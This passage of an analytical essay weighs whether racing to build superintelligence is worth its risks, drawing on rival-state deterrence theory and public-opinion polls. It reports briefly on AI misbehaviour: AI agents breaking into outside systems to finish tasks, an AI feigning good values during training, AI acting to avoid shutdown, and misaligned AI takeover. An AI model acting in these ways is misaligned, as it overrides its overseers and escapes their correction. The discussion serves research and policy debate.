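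The distinction can change whether hurrying is right. China has about a sixth of the world's people. If its leadership were worth 0.2 to people in China and 0.9 to everyone else, v would be about 0.78, and hurrying to stay ahead of China would be a mistake in the worked example. If it were worth only 0.4 to everyone else, v would fall to about 0.37 and hurrying would be right.

The article also challenges the score of 1 for the right leader. If American leadership were worth only 0.8, the break-even value would fall from 0.52 to 0.42. If it were worth no more than Chinese leadership, hurrying would add risk without any benefit.

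A country's record of aggression is still relevant, but it is an uncertain guide to how the country would act without rivals, because past behaviour depends on what the country was able to do. Many of the American interventions took place when no other country could stop them. China has never had that much freedom, so its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would use a decisive advantage. A stronger China might be less restrained, most obviously over Taiwan. Caplan's argument about succession also suggests that even a purely defensive autocracy could have a reason to interfere abroad, since free countries would give its future leaders dangerous ideas.

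### Would a human usurper be worse than a misaligned AI?

Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a misaligned AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person using AI. Most pessimists about human rulers don't go that far. If he is right, v would be negative for a leader who had seized power.

He first compares the character of AIs and humans. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor a model far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

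But an AI or a person who took over would not be average. If an AI took over, part of its training would have failed. Davidson thinks the failure might mostly affect its willingness to accept human control, and that its other values could still be fairly good. A person who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects an AI capable of seizing power to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

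He sees a weakness in his own case. Developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as programming and research, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI trained mostly on such tasks might fill the future with things of little value to people.

Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that this weakness is decisive, because an AI takeover is most likely if alignment is hard, and in that case the AI's values would probably be bad as well. One added that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour is rewarded, so its apparent kindness would be little evidence of its values. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems to complete their tasks, make this objection stronger than it was when Davidson was writing.

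Other readers argued that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. A defender of Davidson replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, whereas a ruler who could replace everyone with AIs would not. One critic answered that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if only their fear, and that a terrible society can improve as long as people survive.

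That last point is the strongest objection to Davidson, unless the ruler's control is permanent. It is weaker against the worry that a ruler would deliberately cause suffering. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome he considers, but in a footnote he makes an exception for futures controlled by people who inflict suffering on purpose.

Even a small chance of such a ruler can lower v a lot, because v is an average over everything the wrong leader might do. If there is a 95 percent chance that the future under that leader is worth 0.6 and a 5 percent chance that it is worth −10, the average is only 0.07, far below the break-even value. Someone who thinks a loss of control could also cause that much suffering would have to lower the score for loss of control too, which would raise v again.

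Davidson's conclusion applies best to a person who has seized power. The leaders of an authoritarian state might be cautious officials who inherited their positions, though ruthless people may also be more likely to rise to the top of such a state. The argument applies to the favoured leader too, since an American official or company chief could also seize power.

### What supporters and critics of racing disagree about

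Two people can accept every probability in the worked example and still disagree about whether to hurry. If one thinks v is 0.3, hurrying scores 0.67 and not hurrying 0.65, but if the other thinks v is 0.7, the scores are 0.77 and 0.79. Neither is obviously unreasonable, and more research on AI safety would not settle the matter because they disagree about politics and human nature.

The two sides also disagree about the probabilities. Aschenbrenner's case for racing, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it, was partly about safety. He wanted "a healthy lead" so that the United States could "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, hurrying now reduces the risk of losing control later. If hurrying cut the risk in the example from 10 percent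 to 8 instead of raising it to 15, it would be better for every v up to 1.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that the plan needs several things to go right. China would have to hold off attacking until the project succeeded. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

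*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival sped up just as much, the right actor's chance of leading would stay at 0.6 while the risk still rose to 15 percent. Hurrying would then be worse for any v above −1.5. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence that pressure makes rivals less careful, although the winner's unsafe choices in its game risked a setback only for the winner, while a real loss of control would hurt everyone.

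Hurrying could also turn the right leader into the wrong one if a rushed national project escaped democratic oversight, as Katzke and Futerman fear. Suppose 20% of right leaders would become wrong ones without hurrying, and 30% with it. If control held, the chance of ending up with a right leader would then be 0.48 without hurrying and 0.49 with it. Because the gain is so small, hurrying would be worthwhile only if v were below about −0.45.

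Critics of racing often reject the choice between accepting more risk and letting the wrong actor lead. In 1962 Hook called the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", although Russell's account makes him sound like someone who preferred extinction to Soviet rule. Hook thought the balance of terror might last until the two sides could agree on controlled disarmament. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about superintelligence. They think the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, so each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

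Although a higher v weakens the case for hurrying when the alternative is a slower race, it strengthens that case when the alternative is no race at all. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state which would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI has less to fear from losing a race, and may be more tempted to break an agreement. Suppose a government values an agreement not to build superintelligence at 0.65, whatever v is. Hurrying scores 0.60 at v = 0, which is worse than the agreement, but 0.72 at v = 0.5, which is better.

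Karnofsky expects people to pay too much attention to who wins and too little to whether everyone loses. He thinks they are overconfident about who the good guys are, and that helping a favourite get ahead is exciting and often profitable. In the example, even a modest bias could change the decision. A supporter whose honest estimate of v was 0.6 should oppose hurrying, but would favour it if bias against the rival lowered that estimate to 0.4.

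## How would rival states respond to each kind of leader?

A rival state has its own view of who should lead in AI, and it may act on that view while it still can. A leader that planned to use its lead for safety might therefore never get the chance. Whether the rival acts depends largely on what it expects to happen to it under that leader, and on whether the leader can change that expectation.

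### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a rising state can't make a credible commitment, meaning a promise others can believe because the state couldn't break it, or would be seen or harmed if it did. A rising state may sincerely promise to demand little once it is stronger, but it will then be able to demand more, and no higher authority can make it keep the promise.

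A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when this leads to war. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 percent of this year. Having all of it forever is then worth 10. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, fighting is worth 5 minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and takes everything from next year on. To keep the peace, the leader can offer at most everything the two states would divide this year, which is worth 1. The rival therefore attacks if its losses from the war would be less than 4. If the leader's chance of winning would rise only from 50 to 55 percent, the leader could always offer enough to keep the peace.

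The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than 4, but an attacker might hope to avoid one. Suppose the loss would be 40, and a limited strike would end the leader's project for good and leave the rival with half of everything. The rival would then strike if it thought the chance of nuclear escalation was below 10 percent.

The rival in Fearon's model fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though it expects no attack and understands the leader's motives perfectly. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

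An intelligence explosion would make the problem worse because power would shift so far and so fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, adds that states would know less about one another's strength. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms run inside it.

### Do democracies make more believable promises?

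In a 1994 paper on domestic audiences, Fearon suggested that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly, because voters punish leaders who publicly commit themselves and then back down. But Jessica Weeks (2008) found in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that democracies had no such advantage over most kinds of autocracy, where powerful insiders can punish a leader much as voters do. Downes and Sechser (2012) found little evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* that democracies' threats work better. All this research is about threats, whereas a leader in AI would need others to believe a promise of restraint.

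In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They cite a survey experiment in which domestic audiences made assurances more credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Foreign governments could also lose their power to punish a country that had outgrown them all.

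Elections also make trust harder, because a rival has to trust the next president as well as the current one. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama's government had reached with Iran three years earlier. An autocrat's intentions can change too, and Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect any leader to become more aggressive once domination is possible.

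A leader's good reputation can matter between nuclear powers, because war between them would be so destructive that even moderate trust may prevent it. Fearon's model seems to support the sceptical view that rivals judge power and ignore constitutions, but only because its rising state always takes as much as it can. Suppose the rival in the example thinks the leader might instead leave it half of everything. If the rival's losses from war would be 1, it needs to be at least 67 percent confident of this to keep the peace. If its losses would be 3, 22 percent is enough.

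### What each leader would look like from outside

No actor has a lead of this kind, and governments seldom publish how they would respond to one, so any comparison is partly guesswork.

| Leader | What its main rivals would probably see | Likely responses short of war | When force becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | An extension of American power | Theft of its models, faster domestic development | Washington appears to be taking control |
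| US government project | An attempt to escape nuclear deterrence | Espionage, sabotage, an emergency project of their own | An intelligence explosion is visibly under way |
| Coalition of US allies | The same project with more territory and control of the chip supply | Pressure on weaker members, a rival coalition | Outsiders have no peaceful leverage left |
| Inclusive international body | A body that its strongest member might capture | Refusal to join, or a secret national project | One member seizes the models |
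| China | A dictatorship that could soon dominate them | Tighter export controls, espionage, sabotage | Washington believes China will reach AGI first |

Private ownership of the leading company would probably do little to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program to broader American state power. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism, so Beijing has little reason to consider Anthropic neutral. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon might suggest some independence from the US government, but the government's retaliation showed how much pressure it can put on the company.

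On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site deliberately because the centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Claude. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI, but they show that private ownership won't protect a data centre once a war has begun.

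A US government project would look more threatening. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see the project as a threat to their existence. Supporters of such a project have encouraged this view. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese strategists think stability depends on the great powers remaining vulnerable to one another.

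Belfield's view that an allied project would frighten rivals less may hold for countries that could hope to join it. China is less likely to be reassured, because the members would include Japan, South Korea and Australia. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Outsiders with no leverage over the coalition's chip supply would also have more reason to turn to theft or force.

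China's official statements favour a more inclusive arrangement. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These statements also suit a country in second place, so they may not predict what China would want if it were first.

If China were ahead, the United States would have more means of stopping it than China has of stopping the United States. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes says he wants the US government to study the feasibility of diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres in case China comes close to AGI first. The arms analyst William Hartung called striking data centres for what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". According to an entry in the OECD's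 monitor of AI incidents, the idea was widely criticised. We can't infer from the proposal that Washington is more willing to strike than Beijing, because it comes from a think tank, not the government, and Chinese planners don't publish their proposals.

### From sabotage to war

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. States have used cyberattacks for sabotage before, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software. A rival could also begin with negotiations, trade restrictions or theft. Theft may be the most tempting of these, because it would help the rival catch up rather than just slow the leader down.

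Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If every state expected this, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are advocating attacks. They say states already have the ability and incentive to sabotage one another's projects, and that careful rules could make the situation stable.

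If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked as intended, no state could become the single leader by racing ahead. Careful and reckless leaders would also face much the same risk of sabotage, since a rival that fears domination has reason to sabotage a project whether or not the project's AI is safe.

MAIM would be harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a rival would have to detect a dangerous AI project inside a data centre, decide when it had gone too far, and have a reliable way to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI may improve security until covert sabotage no longer works, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat. Both sides would then be in a very unstable position. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive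 war.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which deters only while projects remain easy to sabotage. Researchers at RAND suggest spreading data centres out and hardening them, so that a strike would achieve less and fewer states would attempt one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritise resilience instead of winning the race or restricting its pace. Scattered data centres would also be harder for inspectors to find.

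In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A state seemed more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, because the leader would know what its AI could do and might have better weapons, while the follower might still doubt that AGI was possible. This counts against the single-leader argument, which relies on the leader to stop latecomers.

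According to a later version of the paper, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, the risk of an attack depends on four things: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict seems inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if governments believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect whichever country builds it first to keep that advantage. Warning governments about the power of AI could therefore make them both more careful with it and more willing to attack.

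*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives similar reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China could be sure of eliminating the other's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. The first reason for doubt has already weakened, because Chinese official guidance and American company chiefs now both describe AI speeding up its own development.

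Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also turn a crisis over the island into a war that neither side had planned. Because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win.

Fearon himself now doubts that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If governments believe him, they have much less reason to attack early, though they may still do so for fear that he is wrong.

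### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from the summer of 1945 to August 1949. Truman called the bomb a "sacred trust" in October 1945, and many Americans thought the world was lucky that a democracy had built it first.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for the United States to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous facilities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and inspect countries for secret ones. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

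American officials considered this a generous offer. To Soviet leaders, it meant admitting inspectors and giving up their own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and losing their veto in an organisation where America's friends had most of the votes. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order: countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, keep the veto, and work out the controls separately. American officials thought this would disarm the United States without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret.

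That July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported that American policy aimed at world supremacy. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement. A better offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt he would have accepted any plan that stopped it.

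Some people in the West wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The Truman administration did neither. In April 1950, a few months after the monopoly ended, its policy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

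So the Americans' view of themselves was partly right. Their government had the motive for preventive war that Burdette and Demelash describe, and it held back. But it also had practical reasons for restraint. It had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Soviet leaders could not know whether the United States would still hold back once it was stronger, and they had little reason to stake their country's survival on its restraint.

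The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly with espionage and a bomb of its own, and did not attack the United States. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy American bomb factories, while China today has cyberweapons and long-range missiles. The monopoly also ended sooner than American officials expected. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. An AI leader could also overestimate its lead and spend time it doesn't have on safety.

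### What might reassure outsiders?

Sharing benefits with outsiders, as Forethought proposes, would make the leader's success more attractive to rivals, but they would still depend on the leader's goodwill to keep receiving those benefits. Fearon suggests a stronger remedy. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, so they had less reason to attack. The AI equivalent might be giving rivals advanced chips or model weights, which the leader couldn't easily take back, though this would also shorten its lead.

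Guarantees of sovereignty are easy to announce, and Patell and Guest explain why even a gesture that required a large sacrifice might not help. An aggressive leader would gain more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be just as willing to make the sacrifice. A better signal would make the leader lose something only if it broke its promise. For example, it could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it threatened another country's survival. But it would have to value those assets more than domination, and someone beyond its reach would have to hold them.

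The United States could also train its AI to refuse requests to violate another country's sovereignty. Anyone with access to the weights could easily remove this refusal, so rivals would need to know that nobody had done so. The refusal would also have to carry over to each new model. Patell and Guest warn that making it permanent could mean suppressing people's ability to correct the AI, which would increase the risk of losing control.

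Inspectors would have to confirm that the known AI systems were harmless to other states and that no secret ones existed. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the leading AI companies build their most advanced systems on the same chips, and often in the same data centres, as their commercial products. Inspectors might also learn how to build a better model, and their reports could frighten a rival as easily as calm it.

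A seat on the project's governing body would give a rival state early warning, but a minority vote would not let it stop anything. A veto, or a key needed to run the data centres, would protect it much better. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, so its proposal would leave China relying mainly on benefits and promises. China could abuse a key by halting the project to extract concessions, but a key that could only stop the AI would be less dangerous than a share in directing it.

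The leader may not need to reassure rivals completely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one for conquest. The rival might also expect to catch up later, in which case the guarantees would only have to last until then. Several imperfect measures together might be enough to prevent an attack. Regular diplomacy would help the leader judge whether these measures were working. Without it, the leader might not find out that a rival was unconvinced until the rival attacked.

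## Whom do the public and experts trust to control advanced AI?

A leader in AI could face resistance from more than foreign governments. Voters can elect politicians who promise to break up a national project, engineers can refuse to work for it, and customers abroad can switch to a rival's models. How much they would resist depends partly on whom they trust. Pollsters have asked about this trust in many ways, but they rarely ask whom people would trust with a large lead over everyone else, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about the single-leader argument.

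### Partnerships, or none of the above

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025, with answers weighted to represent the whole country. Asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, 72 percent answered 6 or more out of 10. The same share answered 6 or more when asked how concerned they would be if China led. Slightly more, 78 percent, gave at least a 6 to the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, including 48 percent who gave it a 10.

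The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a form of control, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

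Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but someone who distrusted every option would have given the same answer. Such people might resist any of the candidates, while those without an opinion might accept whoever ended up leading.

The partnerships are also vague. A multinational partnership could mean five close allies or a body that includes China. A public-private partnership could mean a national project that the government runs with OpenAI or Anthropic, which is close to what supporters of an American lead have in mind. So someone can consistently want the United States to lead and also prefer a partnership. A coalition with an American majority, like the one Forethought proposes, would satisfy both.

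Respondents' fears were related to their choices. In a statistical model that held age, income, sex and the other ratings constant, people who rated the importance of monitoring at 10 had almost three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as people who rated it at 5. The same difference in concern about China was associated with twice the odds of choosing the US government, but had no reliable association with support for a multinational partnership. If these fears shape people's preferences, AI accidents would increase public support for an international project, and tension with China would increase support for a national one.

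### How much do Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes from the same survey that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. That is a strong conclusion to draw from answers as low as 6 out of 10. A smaller majority, about 57 percent, answered 8 or more.

A question with verbal answer options drew a less enthusiastic response. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent to 34 percent). The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and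 over choosing one of those two answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

Most Americans also seem willing to give up some of a lead in AI for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that these might make the United States lose its lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

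These answers suggest that an American leader who slowed down for safety would have a good deal of public support. But few Americans believe the United States is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. A president who relied on an American lead to allow time for a pause would first have to convince the public that the lead existed.

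### Who should decide whether to build it?

Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. It published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the answer because it campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

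Respondents read descriptions of expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task. For both, their top three choices to make the decision were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The technology companies developing the systems came fourth.

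The descriptions mentioned arguments on both sides, so the wording does not seem badly slanted. The sponsor is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions. An institute that wanted America to win a race might have asked which country should build superhuman AI first, and scientific organisations would not have been among the answers. The single-leader argument is also hard to apply to scientific organisations, since none is close to running a frontier project.

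Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. The 24 percent with high scores favoured scientific organisations, while the 15 percent with low scores put technology companies first. Some of the points were for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so the score partly measures awareness of the dangers. The result therefore doesn't establish that people trust companies less once they understand AI. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were, like the low scorers, more open to company involvement.

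Many people don't want anyone to build superhuman AI yet. In the 2025 survey, 64 percent thought developers should never build it or should build it only after confirming they could make it safe and controllable, and 30 percent chose never. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a year later, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People with this view have no reason to pick a favourite leader, which may explain some of the "none of the above" answers in the RAND survey.

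Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey took the danger of a power grab about as seriously as loss of control. Sixty-five percent considered the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, and 66 percent said the same about AI becoming impossible to control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. "People" includes terrorists and criminals as well as presidents and chief executives, so this does not measure fear of the leader alone. Still, anyone who argues for accepting one very powerful actor to avoid loss of control is prioritizing the danger that fewer of these respondents put first.

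### Trust across 25 countries

In the broadest comparison of possible leaders, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States how much they trusted several governments and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The interviews took place in early 2025. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 percent had at least some trust in the EU, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Each median is the middle country's figure, so populous countries count no more than small ones. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports median distrust of 48 percent for the United States and 60 percent for China.

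The American advantage over China is smaller than it looks. The survey included the United States and many of its allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but nobody in China. In Indonesia and South Africa, which have both since joined China's AI cooperation organisation, people were more likely to trust China than the United States. In 19 of the countries surveyed, younger adults were more likely than older adults to trust China.

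People's trust mostly seems to have reflected their general opinion of each power. Those who liked the United States, China or the EU overall were more likely to trust it on AI. Trust in the United States was higher among people on the political right and among European supporters of right-wing populist parties. Those supporters trusted the EU less than other Europeans did.

Respondents tended to trust their own country most, with a median of 55 percent. The figure was 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia, but only 22 percent in Greece. This complicates any plan in which one country leads, because the leader would be a foreign country to most people; Americans, for example, are about 4 percent of the world's population.

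The EU's good result came from a question about regulation, so it doesn't show support for a European superintelligence project. The EU has a detailed AI law but no developer at the frontier. Someone could reasonably trust it to write rules for chatbots and still not want it to control the world's most powerful AI.

### Washington and the companies

Americans' trust in their own government varies a lot with the question. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 44 percent trusted "the United States" to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from an Ipsos survey, conducted at almost the same time, that asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31 percent of Americans said yes, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and the highest was Singapore's 81 percent.

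In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively, and 25 percent had at least some. The same question had produced 29 percent in August 2024, so the drop from 44 percent within a year does not show that trust collapsed. Most of that difference is probably due to wording, because the question that produced 44 percent named the country instead of the government.

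The national totals also hide a reversal between the parties, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) documents. These are the shares of Americans with little or no confidence:

| Respondents | Government to regulate AI, 2024 | Government to regulate AI, 2026 | Companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 | Companies to develop AI responsibly, 2026 |
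|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans and leaners | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats and leaners | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president at the time of the first survey and Donald Trump at the time of the second. Trust in a democratic government to lead in AI is therefore partly trust in whoever is in office. A project that one party's voters accepted in 2026 could lose their support after the next election and gain the support of the other party's voters, so its public support might depend on the timing of elections, which has nothing to do with AI.

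Few registered voters want the president to oversee AI. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) surveyed 1,001 of them in December 2025 and found that 28 percent chose the technology industry for the role, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A centralised American project would probably answer to the president more than to the other three. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

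The public trusts companies slightly more than the federal government on AI in some surveys. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 33 percent of respondents had at least some confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 25 percent had that much confidence in the government to regulate it. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, more people distrusted than trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly, by 14 points, and the federal government scored lower still. But in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29 percent did not have much, and only 3 percent had a lot.

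The word "responsibility" can make support for companies look stronger than it is. In the May 2026 *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 54 percent of 1,002 voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51 percent said this of the federal government. Some may have wanted companies to govern themselves, while others may have meant that whoever builds a dangerous product should have to make it safe. The same voters favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries over acting independently by 51 to 49. About 6 in 10 Democrats preferred coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred independence, so the RAND respondents' preference for multinational partnerships might not last through a partisan debate.

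### What AI researchers think

AI researchers and the American public disagreed about whether to trust the military with AI well before the current race. In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that university researchers came first with 50 percent, followed by the US military with 49 percent. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and other colleagues put similar questions to 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that these researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

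That 2019 survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates Anthropic, and the researchers who trusted an international organisation to shape AI were not imagining such an organisation in sole control of a superintelligence.

Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, choosing people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. They were far more hopeful about the technology than the public was. For example, 73 percent expected it to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. But they were nearly as doubtful as the public about the government and companies in charge of it. According to Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 53 percent of the experts and 62 percent of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively,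 and 55 percent of the experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

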